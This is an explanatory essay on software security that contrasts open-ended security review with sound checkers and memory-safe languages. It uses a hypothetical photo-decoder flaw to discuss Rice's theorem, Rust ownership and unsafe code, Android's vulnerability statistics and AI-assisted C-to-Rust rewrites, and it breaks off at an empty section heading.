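# Shrinking the attack surface instead of building smarter security reviewers

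## Why security review is open-ended and how fixed rules narrow it

Software security means keeping a computer system from doing what its owner does not want, even though someone may be trying to make it do so. Much of this work is done by reviewers, people or AI systems that look for security flaws by reading a program's code and trying to think of what an attacker could do with it. They have to cover the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can supply input to the system or act on it. The alternative is to change the software. Programmers accept limits on how they write a program so that a fairly simple tool can confirm that it follows a fixed rule, whatever an attacker sends it. The value of accepting those limits depends on why review is so hard and why a tool cannot simply take it over.

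Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, traced the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use of information, which is "a negative kind of requirement". One demonstration can show that a website displays photos, but showing that nobody can misuse it takes an argument that covers every possible threat, including those nobody has thought of. They sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. The list is short, but they defined "unauthorised" as contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, and people rarely write all of those wishes down.

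Even a question about one person and one file tends to lead to more questions. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could access file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those permissions, and so on.

### A photo service with a bad length field

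Suppose a company runs a website where people upload and share photos. The server program includes an image decoder, written in C, that turns an uploaded file into a grid of pixels. The same program holds a secret key that it uses to sign links that open private albums. Anyone who learns the key can forge a link to any album on the site.

Suppose an image file stores its caption as a length followed by the text. The decoder reads the length, copies that many bytes, and passes the copy to the web page. An attacker uploads a file whose length field is 64, but the file ends after the five bytes of "hello". The decoder still copies 64 bytes, including 59 bytes of whatever the program had stored next to the file in memory, and the web page displays them under the photo.

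Most of the time those 59 bytes will be useless. But an upload takes almost no effort, the attacker can repeat it thousands of times, and eventually the bytes may include a piece of the key. Nothing crashes, and the upload looks ordinary in the server's log. A memory-safe language would compare the length with the data actually there, but C does not, so it allows the copy. A single line of code fixes the bug by making that comparison and rejecting the record if the length is too large. It is harder to notice that the line is missing from a decoder that may run to tens of thousands of lines.

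### Two questions about the same code

A security reviewer must judge whether anything an attacker might do could cause any harm, without a list of the possible attacks or harms. A reviewer who spots the caption flaw can still miss a file of a few kilobytes that unpacks into an image 100,000 pixels on a side and exhausts the server's memory. The camera may also have stored the photographer's home coordinates in the file, and the page would then leak them to strangers without any programming mistake in the usual sense. An employee may even have copied the key to a poorly guarded test machine, which is a flaw outside the code. Finding these problems takes knowledge of compression, privacy and how offices work, so it is reasonable to think that good security review needs broad intelligence.

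A checker (here, a program that examines other programs) gets a much smaller question, namely whether one stated property holds on every input. Such a property is an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever the program runs. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, tie the idea to particular points in a program: the property has to hold there in any execution, with any input. For the caption, the point that matters is the copy. Write *p* for the position of the caption's first byte, *e* for the position just past the end of the file, and *n* for the number in the length field. The invariant is

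*n* ≤ *e* − *p*

With the attacker's file, *e* − *p* is 5 and *n* is 64, so the condition fails. An inequality like this is also a small specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do.

There are about 10^2408 different files of a thousand bytes, too many to test, but an argument can cover them all. If the program compares *n* with *e* − *p* just before the copy, stops when *n* is larger, and changes none of the three values in between, then the invariant holds at the copy for every possible file. The attacker's ingenuity can't break the invariant, because any attack has to arrive as a file and the argument covers every file. Unfortunately, the check doesn't catch the home coordinates, because they also satisfy the inequality.

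### Rice's theorem

No tool can check every C program for reads past the end of a buffer, always finish and never be wrong. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), by which every non-trivial semantic question about programs in a general-purpose language is undecidable. RWTH Aachen's *Static Program Analysis* (2014) presents the theorem as a fundamental limit of the field.

"Undecidable" means that no procedure always finishes with the correct answer. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Semantic" means that the property depends on what a program does, not on how its text looks. Whether a program contains the word "copy" is easy to check and falls outside the theorem, because it depends only on the text. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) defines a semantic property of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model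 of a computer, as one that two machines accepting the same inputs must either both have or both lack.

The proof leans on an older result. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. (If there were one, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite of the verdict.) So suppose a company offers a perfect over-read detector, *D*. Take any program *M* and any input *w*, and build a new program *N* that ignores its own input and does the following:

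1. Run *M* on *w*, inside an interpreter that keeps *M* itself from reading out of bounds.
2. Copy 64 bytes out of a five-byte buffer.

*N* reaches the bad copy and over-reads if *M* stops on *w*, but never reaches it if *M* runs forever. Running *D* on *N* would therefore reveal whether *M* stops on *w*. Since *M* and *w* could be anything, *D* would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so no such *D* can exist.

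The general proof works the same way. Suppose that some program *T* has a given property of what programs accept, and that a program accepting nothing lacks it (if not, argue about the opposite property). Let *N* run *M* on *w* and then behave exactly like *T*. Then *N* has the property exactly when *M* stops. An over-read needed its own version of the argument because it concerns how a program runs, not which inputs it accepts. Wellesley College applies the result to everyday questions, including whether a program sets a variable before using it and whether it satisfies a given specification.

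The theorem rules out any single procedure that is right about all programs, but many individual programs are easy to settle. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a tool could step through every state the machine can be in, though a single megabyte already has around 2^8,000,000 of them. The limit applies to anything that runs on a computer, including an AI reviewer of any ability. A more intelligent reviewer can judge a larger share of programs correctly, but never all of them.

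### Three ways round it

According to course notes from the University of Oregon, an analysis can have only two of three properties at once: being automatic, being certain to finish, and being exact. Wellesley College gives two practical responses, restricting the system and approximating the answer. A third response is to give up full automation and ask for a proof.

Restricting the language removes whatever made the question hard. If programmers cannot write a read without a length comparison, no tool has to search for missing comparisons. However, some programs become slower to run or impossible to write.

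A tool can also support the whole language but reject some harmless programs. Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis* distinguishes between asking whether a variable *can* have some value at a given line and whether it *must*. An over-read checker has to work with "can". It estimates generously which values *n* can have when the copy runs, and accepts the program only if all of them fit. If the company's upload page already discards every file with a wrong length, the decoder is harmless as the company uses it, but a checker that examines only the decoder will still reject it. Møller and Schwartzbach treat this kind of approximation as the general condition of automated reasoning about software.

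Alternatively, the recipient can demand a proof that the decoder never over-reads. Finding one for a large decoder may take ingenuity, and no procedure will find one for every safe decoder. Checking a finished proof is routine, since each step has to follow from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. The decoder's author can therefore find the proof by any means, and the recipient only has to check it. This does not get around Rice's theorem either, since the recipient will reject a harmless program if its author cannot find a proof.

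### What soundness costs

All three methods reject some programs that would have done no damage. They do this to be sound, which means never accepting a program that violates the property being checked. In the table, "harmful" means only that the program can break the stated rule.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless program** | Right answer | False alarm, the price of soundness |
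| **Harmful program** | Missed flaw, which soundness excludes | Right answer |

A checker that never raises a false alarm is called complete. By Rice's theorem, no automatic checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete for over-reads in a full programming language, so it must either miss some over-reads or raise some false alarms. Testing can find an over-read, but passing a thousand tests does not rule one out. A sound checker misses no over-reads but raises false alarms on some safe programs.

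Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that rejects every program is sound, though useless. A checker's usefulness depends on how many harmless programs it accepts and how much work it takes to change the rest into a form it can accept. If false alarms are too frequent, programmers will look for a way to switch the checker off, and doing so removes the guarantee.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about access controls still gives a good reason to prefer false alarms. They advised designers to deny access by default and list what to permit. A mistake in such a list tends to shut out somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets in somebody who should stay out and may go unnoticed for a long time. Similarly, a programmer whose decoder is rejected finds out that afternoon, but a wrongly accepted decoder may go unnoticed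 until an attacker exploits it.

### Small trusted parts and few privileges

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. While the photo company relies on careful programming to keep its key secret, that base includes the whole decoder, because one bad line anywhere can leak the key. Once a sound checker vets every version, the company no longer has to trust the decoder to avoid over-reads. Even if its author were careless or hostile, the decoder would not read past the end of the file. The company still has to trust the checker, the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions, the operating system and the processor. That is not necessarily less to trust, since a compiler can be far larger than an image decoder, but many other programs depend on the same compiler, so the company is not alone in wanting it to be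 correct.

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper apply here. One of them, economy of mechanism, says to keep a design as small and simple as possible. They reason that errors that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Finding these errors takes line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small design. The caption flaw is an error of this kind. Every legitimate photo has a correct length field, so the decoder could run for years without a sign of trouble.

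Least privilege means that each program and each user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The decoder needs the uploaded file and somewhere to put the pixels, but it doesn't need the key. If the company moves the decoder into a separate program that never holds the key, the attacker's upload returns 59 bytes of other image data. That is still a flaw, and it could embarrass the company if the bytes come from another customer's photo, but it doesn't give the attacker access to the private albums. Least privilege also reduces reviewing work because, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, there are fewer programs to audit when a question comes up about misuse of a privilege. To check direct use of the key, a reviewer can start with the small program that signs links.

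The same paper warns that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole. For example, a photo service with a flawless decoder will keep publishing its customers' home coordinates until a person decides that this is a harm. People still have to choose the rules and look for damage that no rule covers, whether or not a list of proven invariants makes that search easier.

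Security also poses an awkward case for one proposal about advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could get general capabilities without general-purpose agents by building a wide range of AI services, each performing tasks for a client. In a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) described services as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The leading example is translation, which stays a narrow task of turning one text into another however much the system knows about the world. Drexler names computer security among the services that developers could build as largely distinct systems, but leaves open how many tasks would be as well bounded as translation. Security differs from translation because an attacker studies the defence and tries whatever the designers left out, such as an obscure file format or a tired administrator.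 A service that has to anticipate all this seems to need knowledge of nearly everything and the ability to plan against an opponent, which pushes it towards general cognition. Checking a proof of one invariant requires neither, since the checker takes a program and a proof and returns a yes or no. Drexler does remark that practical operating systems can already provide mathematically provable, "hence unhackable", guarantees, and links to seL4, a small operating-system core that comes with such proofs. But "unhackable" is too strong, because a proof covers only the properties in its specification, and only if the trusted computing base is correct, so an attacker can still target anything else.

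## Memory-safe languages

The caption flaw in the photo service is a memory error, and programmers can rule out nearly all such errors by choosing a memory-safe language. Memory safety guarantees that a program accesses only memory it validly holds, staying within bounds and never using memory after freeing it. Java, Python and JavaScript have offered this guarantee for decades, but they manage memory while the program runs, which slows it and gives the programmer less control. Partly for that reason, many operating systems, browsers and image decoders are still written in C or C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, provides the guarantee with roughly as much control as C, and much of the recent evidence concerns it.

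### Spatial and temporal errors

*Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (van Oorschot, 2023) distinguishes four levels of memory safety. The first protects against both spatial and temporal errors. A spatial error is an access to the wrong place, such as a read or write past the end of a buffer. A temporal error is an access at the wrong time, usually after the program has freed the memory. The higher levels deal with uninitialized variables, memory that a program fails to free, and conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time.

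The caption flaw is a spatial read, and a spatial write can do more damage. Suppose the photo decoder calculates how many bytes to reserve for an image by multiplying width by height, at one byte per pixel, and stores the result in a 32-bit number. That number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, and in C a larger result wraps round and starts again from zero. A file that declares 65,536 by 65,537 pixels therefore gets a buffer of only 65,536 bytes, because the true product is 2^32 + 65,536. The decoder keeps writing past the end of the buffer for as long as the file supplies pixels, so the attacker controls how much is written and what it contains. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48174* (2025) records a real flaw of this type in libavif, a C library for AVIF images, where adding an offset to a size could overflow and cause a buffer overflow.

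Temporal errors arise because a C program must request memory and later free it for reuse. Suppose the decoder frees a caption when it meets a damaged record but keeps the pointer (the caption's address in memory) and uses it again at the end. By then the program may have stored something else at that address. If the attacker can control what is stored there, perhaps by placing another caption later in the file, the decoder will treat the attacker's bytes as its own data. Programmers call this a use after free. Freeing the same memory twice is another temporal error, and it can corrupt the program's records of which memory is in use.

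### How a memory error becomes a takeover

A program's memory holds the addresses of code to run as well as data. When one function calls another, the program stores the address to return to, often close to the called function's own data. A write that runs past the end of a buffer can replace that address with one the attacker chose, and the processor will jump there when the function finishes. A use after free can have the same result if the stale pointer points to a record containing the address of a function to call.

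Operating systems make memory flaws harder to exploit by preventing data from running as instructions and by randomising memory addresses each time a program starts. Attackers get around the first defence by chaining together fragments of the program's own code, and the second by finding an over-read that reveals where those fragments are. The caption flaw looked like a slow way to find a key, but it could also supply the addresses needed to exploit a second flaw.

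Once the attacker's instructions run inside the photo server, they can do whatever the server can do, including reading the whole key. By contrast, a flaw that bypasses a permission check generally exposes one set of information and is usually reachable only by code already on the device (Google, 2022). This difference is reflected in Android's 2022 security bulletins, where memory errors made up 36% of the vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. Memory errors also accounted for 78% of the Android flaws with confirmed real-world attacks over the preceding few years.

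Before Rust, most of the serious flaws in large C and C++ products were memory errors. Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* collects vendors' own figures for the share of vulnerabilities that were memory errors. The share was around 70% at both Microsoft and Chrome, and at Apple it was 173 of the 261 vulnerabilities fixed over the life of iOS 12.

### Bounds checks and ownership

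AdaCore, a company that makes programming tools, notes that a language can enforce memory safety through compiler rules, run-time checks, or both. Rust uses both. Run-time checks catch most spatial errors, and the compiler catches temporal ones.

Rust guards against spatial errors by storing the length of a run of bytes with its address and checking each access against that length, unless the compiler can show that the check is unnecessary. If the photo decoder were in Rust, asking for 64 bytes when five remain would stop the program with an error. A programmer who wants the server to keep running can use a variant that returns either the bytes or an explicit "nothing", and the code will not compile unless it handles the second case somehow. Both versions check that *n* ≤ *e* − *p*, which the C decoder did not. Even if the multiplication for the oversized image wraps round, the bounds check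 stops the first write beyond byte 65,536.

Checking for temporal errors would add a lot of overhead to a running program, so Rust restricts how programs may refer to memory. Rust's *What Is Ownership?* sets out the rules. Each value has exactly one owner at a time, normally a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, usually at the closing brace of the block that declared it, the program frees the value. A C programmer has to pair every allocation with exactly one free, whereas the Rust compiler inserts the free itself.

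Assignment shows why there can be only one owner. Suppose a variable `a` owns a caption and the programmer writes `let b = a;`. Rust copies the caption's address and length into `b` but not the text itself, so both variables point to the same text. If both remained valid, the program would free the text twice. Rust therefore treats the assignment as a move, which makes `b` the owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of `a`. A programmer who wants two captions has to copy the text explicitly. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs, so they add no work at run time.

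### Borrowing and a program that the compiler rejects

Programs would be tedious to write if every use of a value moved it, so Rust lets code borrow a value through a reference, which gives access without ownership. According to UC San Diego's summary of the rule, a value can at any moment have either many shared references for reading or one mutable reference for writing, but not both.

Rust's ban on mixing shared and mutable references prevents errors that are easy to miss. Suppose a program keeps a list of captions, takes a reference to the first one and then adds another to the list. If the list has run out of room, the program moves it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one. In C++, the old reference would point at freed memory. In Rust, adding a caption requires a mutable reference to the list while the shared reference is still in use, so the code does not compile.

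A reference must also not outlast the value it refers to. The compiler enforces this with lifetimes, the parts of the program over which each reference has to be valid. The following program breaks the rule:

```rust
fn main() {
    let caption;
    {
        let file = String::from("hello");
        caption = &file;
    }
    println!("{caption}");
}
```

The variable `file` owns the text "hello", and `caption` borrows it (the `&` makes a reference). `file` goes out of scope at the inner closing brace, and the program frees the text. The last line would then print whatever was in that memory. The compiler compares the two lifetimes, finds that `caption` is used after `file` goes out of scope, and reports that `file` "does not live long enough". Moving the last line inside the inner braces fixes the error. Brown University's *Validating References with Lifetimes* explains the same mistake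 using a number instead of text.

The check also rejects some harmless programs, as any sound checker sometimes must. In an example from Brown University, a function takes two pieces of text and returns a reference to the longer one. Its signature, the line that declares its inputs and output, guarantees only that the result is valid while both inputs are. One program calls this function, frees the shorter text and then prints the result. A person can work out that the result must be the longer text, which is still in memory, but the compiler relies on the signature and rejects the program. In return, the compiler can check each function separately against the signatures of the functions it calls, without following every path through the whole program.

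### Unsafe code

Some necessary operations can't pass the Rust compiler's safety checks. A driver has to write to a fixed hardware address, and a call into a C library runs code that the compiler never examines. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* gives another example, data structures that depend on several parts of a program changing the same memory. O'Reilly's *Unsafe Code* mentions many valuable techniques that Rust cannot recognise as safe.

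For these cases Rust has the keyword `unsafe`, which lets the programmer do five extra things: follow a raw pointer (an address with no guarantees), call a function marked unsafe, use a global variable that can change, implement an interface marked unsafe, and read a union (memory that can be interpreted in more than one way). The borrowing rules and ordinary bounds checks still apply inside an unsafe block. According to Rust's reference manual, such a block carries proof obligations, meaning that the programmer must verify what the compiler could not.

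The usual practice is to put the block inside a function that is safe to call whatever arguments it receives. For the caption, such a function could look like this:

```rust
fn caption(data: &[u8], p: usize, n: usize) -> Option<&[u8]> {
    if p <= data.len() && n <= data.len() - p {
        Some(unsafe { data.get_unchecked(p..p + n) })
    } else {
        None
    }
}
```

The call to `get_unchecked` skips the bounds check, so it is valid only if the range lies inside the data, which the `if` line ensures. (The ordinary checked version would be a better choice here, since it does the same job in one call.) A reviewer who has read these few lines knows that no caller, even a hostile one, can make the function read out of bounds, so they don't need to check the calls to it elsewhere in the program.

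But the compiler does not check that the wrapper is correct. If someone deleted the comparison with `n`, the function would still compile and count as safe, and every caller could over-read. *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems* (2024) warns that falsely declaring such a function safe can undermine Rust's basic guarantee.

Sometimes the reviewer also has to read code outside the unsafe block. Rust's growable list, for instance, stores its own length, and its unsafe code relies on that number. A line of safe code elsewhere in the same module could set the length too high. Code outside the module can't change the length directly because it is private, so the review can stop at the module's boundary.

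*A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), which drew on 19 interviews and a survey with 160 valid responses, found that most participants used unsafe code to call functions in other languages. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, tells developers to avoid unsafe blocks outside a short list of justified cases. The list includes calling C, provided the programmer puts a safe wrapper around it. The wrapper controls what reaches the C code but doesn't fix mistakes inside it. If the photo company only wrapped its old decoder in a Rust interface, the caption attack would still work.

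Some programmers argue that a language that allows unsafe code is not memory-safe at all. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes the dispute and quotes Andrew Kelley, the creator of the language Zig, who proposed a mode that would be "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)". Kelley has a point, because a program with unsafe blocks is memory-safe only if those blocks are correct. However, Java also depends on unsafe code being correct, and few people call Java unsafe. Google notes that every Java process on Android runs on top of native code, yet memory errors in Android's Java code are exceptionally rare. How much it matters in practice that a language allows unsafe code depends on how many flaws result.

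If the photo service were fully rewritten in Rust, the caption attack would only cause a failed upload. Code outside the unsafe blocks could not leak the key through an over-read. That guarantee also depends on the compiler and the standard library, and Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports errors in the library that safe code can trigger. The image of 100,000 pixels a side could still exhaust the server's memory. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports two denial-of-service flaws that similarly survived the translation of C programs into Rust. The home coordinates would still reach the web page. Memory safety also does not stop an attacker from tampering with a package that the decoder uses. The Russian-language report *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026) describes such an attack on the Rust package arrayref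 in August 2026.

### Android's measurements

Android provides some of the most detailed figures on what happens when a large project changes language. Google began writing new code in Rust, Java and Kotlin and left most of its old C and C++ code alone. One reason was a finding, summarised by the security vendor ThreatDown, that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code and that their number decays exponentially as code ages.

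By Google's count, annual memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) gives a later figure of fewer than 50. In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. That share covers Google's own code and outside open-source code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. The data did not cover all of 2025, but Android's 90-day patch window made large changes unlikely.

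Rust does not account for all of this decline. Java and Kotlin are memory-safe too, and over the same years Google added hardened memory allocators and did more fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks. Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, but reasonably argued that other projects had adopted the same tools without seeing a comparable shift. The fall in the absolute number of memory-safety flaws is better evidence than the fall in their share, which would also drop if other kinds of flaw became more common.

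Vander Stoep also compared vulnerability densities. Android had one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. That is about 5,000 times higher, but Vander Stoep claims only a reduction of more than 1,000 times.

The one Rust case was in CrabbyAVIF, an AVIF image decoder much like the photo company's. Its unsafe code had a buffer overflow, which Google fixed before any public release and labelled CVE-2025-48530 so that the patch would get priority. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have prevented exploitation anyway. It surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory. The crash reports didn't clearly identify the overflow as the cause, which slowed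 the diagnosis, but Google has since corrected this problem with the reports.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as historical C and C++, one would expect around 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities in them, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep is not sure why the number is so low but suggests that most of Rust's checks still apply there, that wrapping unsafe code keeps the reasoning about it local, and that unsafe blocks get extra scrutiny. Google's software for ultra-wideband radio, which measures distances between devices, had two uses of unsafe code in 2022, and the attention they attracted led its developers to a possible timing bug. In a photo decoder of 30,000 lines, 4% would be 1,200 lines, which a person can read carefully in a few days along with the surrounding code they rely on.

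### How solid is the factor of a thousand?

One event is very little data, so the first thing to check is chance. If flaws turn up independently of one another, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, and with an expected number μ the probability of seeing one or none is

e^(−μ) (1 + μ)

This probability falls to 2.5% when μ is about 5.6, the upper end of the usual 95% interval. That would be 5.6 flaws in 5 million lines, or 1.1 per million, which is still roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The conclusion would therefore change little even if the observed count was low by chance.

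However, the interval covers only flaws that people have found. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022, so at least two thirds of the 5 million were under three years old when Vander Stoep counted, whereas attackers and researchers have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer. They will surely find more flaws in the Rust code. But most vulnerabilities are in new code, so the Rust code should have been at its most vulnerable in this period, and only one flaw had appeared.

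The baseline is uncertain too. In 2022 Google put the vulnerability density above one per thousand lines in "many" C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC (short-range radio). Attackers look hardest at those components because they process untrusted data, and a typical C component may have fewer vulnerabilities per line. At the historical density, 1.5 million lines would have contained about 1,500 vulnerabilities, but Google claimed only that Rust had probably prevented "hundreds". Historical C++ is also a poor proxy for the C++ that the same engineers would write today with modern tools, and Vander Stoep gives no density for that.

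Finally, nobody assigned languages to projects at random. Google's early Rust components included its cryptographic key store and ultra-wideband software, which are sensitive and would otherwise have been written in C++. Even so, teams may have picked Rust for new, well-defined work and stayed with C++ when they had to work within complicated old code.

The table shows how the gap shrinks if several of these worries are justified at once. The two tenfold corrections are illustrations, not measurements. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

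| Assumption | Rust flaws per million lines | C and C++ flaws per million lines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw in 5 million lines | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 times |
| Upper 95% limit for that one flaw | 1.1 | 1,000 | 900 times |
| Searchers have found only a tenth of the Rust flaws | 11 | 1,000 | 90 times |
| Comparable C and C++ code is ten times better than the historical figure | 11 | 100 | 9 times |

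The exact factor is uncertain, but it would take several large errors in the same direction to remove most of the advantage. A comparison within one component also supports it. After Firefox's developers replaced its CSS code, which works out how a web page should look, they reviewed the old version's security bugs. Gaynor quotes their estimate that Rust would have prevented 51 of them, or 73.9%. Even if Rust removed every memory error, about a quarter of that component's security bugs would have remained.

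### Less time in review

Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes to Android to find out whether memory safety makes programmers and reviewers much slower, and the results favoured Rust. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate, or how often engineers have to withdraw a change after accepting it, was about four times lower in Rust.

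To address some obvious objections, the comparison covers only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and groups those changes by size. Rust code does slightly more per line, which if anything favours C++. The difference in revisions has held since 2023. But the C++ changes may more often touch old code, where a small edit can break something elsewhere, and grouping by size does not correct for that. Vander Stoep suspects that the team's growing experience with Rust explains part of the improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024.

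These figures cover code review in general, most of which is not about security. A shorter review could be a less careful one, although the lower rollback rate makes that less likely. Reviews of safe Rust are plausibly shorter because the compiler has already checked that pointers are still valid, so reviewers no longer have to check this on every line.

### Why CVE counts mislead

Another way to compare languages is to count their entries in the CVE database, a public catalogue of reported vulnerabilities. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) objects to using such counts to argue that Rust is not really memory-safe, on the grounds that the Rust and C/C++ communities treat potential memory errors differently.

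A library function might return the first *n* bytes of a buffer without checking *n*. In C, its documentation would require *n* to be no larger than the buffer's length. If an application passes a larger number, the application is at fault and the library gets no CVE. In Rust, a function that can read out of bounds when called from safe code is defective, regardless of its documentation. Its maintainers may publish a vulnerability even if no real program has passed a bad value. A Rust library could therefore have a CVE for one such function while a C library full of them has none. CVE-2025-48530 is also unusual because it records a flaw that never reached a public release.

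The totals also mix different kinds of flaw. According to *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026), a Rust working group has collected over 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code. Lists like this can include flaws unrelated to memory, such as Kobzol's example of a programmer forgetting to check that a visitor to the administrators' page is an administrator. It is hard to conclude much from the number without knowing how many entries are memory errors, how many lines of code the list covers and how many of the flaws anyone could exploit.

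Monthly patch totals also do not show whether Android's Rust code is getting better or worse, because they depend on how hard people and AI tools are searching as well as on how many flaws exist. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports 216 Android fixes in November 2026, 23 of them critical, whereas Google's bulletins averaged about 20 vulnerabilities a month in the years up to 2022. The two counts may not cover the same components.

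The amount of Rust to measure is growing quickly, in part because AI agents now write so much of it. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (nikomatsakis, 2026) quotes an engineer as saying that Meta's staff had written twice as much in-house Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined. This code will be a harder test than Android's first 5 million lines, because fewer of its authors will have read every line. It is also nearly all new, whereas the photo company's decoder is old C that works on every legitimate photo. Rewriting that decoder by hand could take months and introduce new mistakes in how it reads images.

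## Making existing C and C++ code memory-safe

The photo company could avoid months of rewriting the decoder by hand. It could have an AI system translate the code into Rust, compile the existing C with a different compiler that adds checks, or run the old code on a processor that checks memory accesses. These options differ in which errors they stop, how much they slow the program and how much work they leave for people. The company could also leave the decoder alone, which Google has argued is often the right choice for old code.

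### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted Rust rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images with only about 3,000 lines of code. According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, the engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils first had Google's Gemini model produce Rust that kept the C library's names for functions and data, so that programs written for the old library could call the new one. People then corrected Gemini's handling of ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust exchanges pointers with C, which requires unsafe code.

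Google checked whether the two versions behaved alike by decoding more than 30 million real GIFs with both and comparing the images bit by bit. It also used differential fuzzing, feeding the same malformed files to the old and new versions and looking for differences. The fuzzing ran for six days and 200 million rounds, and Gemini helped fix the discrepancies.

Differential fuzzing needs no written specification of GIF decoding, because the old program serves as one. However, it can't detect a mistake that both versions make, and when they disagree, someone may have to work out which is right. Here the fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C: an edge case in the decompressor and an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. When outside researchers later reported the second fault, Google's production systems were already running the Rust version. NVD's *CVE-2026-26740*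 describes that fault as a buffer overflow that lets a remote attacker cause a denial of service.

The Rust library was about as fast as the C one. Google then removed the operating-system sandboxes in which it had been decoding images. This shortened the slowest responses, but there is now one less barrier to contain a mistake in the remaining unsafe code. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

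### Larger rewrites

InfoQ (2026) reports that WhatsApp also relied on differential fuzzing when it replaced a C++ media library. WhatsApp built the whole Rust version alongside the C++ one and switched only after testing that the two were compatible.

A comparison of old and rewritten code has to include the part where the flaw is. The company Runtime Verification rewrote Linux parsing code that had contained a known vulnerability. The old code counted the items in its input, reserved memory for that many, and then parsed the input again to fill the memory. The flaw was a mismatch between the count and the parse. The engineers kept the counting step in their tests because the flaw could not have occurred in either version if they had tested only the parser with a large buffer.

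Rewriting bigger programs has become surprisingly cheap. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses two AI-assisted rewrites of curl, a widely used data transfer program. One reportedly cost $8,600. Stenberg, who maintains the original, is not very impressed, because AI models have trained on curl's code for years, its documentation is extensive, and thousands of test cases show whether a new version works. Stenberg's main point is that writing the code once was never the hard part, since curl is the product of many years of decisions and user feedback. An obscure image decoder with a dozen tests would be much harder to translate with confidence.

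A translation can also pass its tests and still lack most of Rust's guarantee. The JavaScript runtime Bun moved to Rust from Zig, another language that leaves much of memory safety to the programmer. According to Bun (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which owns Bun, for much of the work. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* reports around 13,000 unsafe blocks in the result. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take over 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The blocks are there because a line-by-line translation keeps the old program's ways of using pointers, many of which Rust's rules forbid. Removing them means redesigning how the program organises its data.

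### The TRACTOR programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding tools that would do this redesign automatically. Its *TRACTOR* programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to produce code that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's work, which rules out output full of unsafe blocks. The teams combine language models with static analysis, which examines a program's text, and dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. DARPA says MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the tools and publishes the benchmarks.

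TRACTOR is still a research programme. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that a team from four universities received a $5 million award in July 2025. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, August 2026) describes Intel's work on improving language models' translations and on testing at scale whether the Rust is equivalent to the C. A related project, Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, aims to prove equivalence formally, even for concurrent programs.

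A translation is usefully "equivalent" if it behaves like the C program on every input that causes no memory error, and stops or reports a failure on inputs that do. The two versions should therefore behave differently on the photo company's malicious caption.

### Compiling the same C with checks

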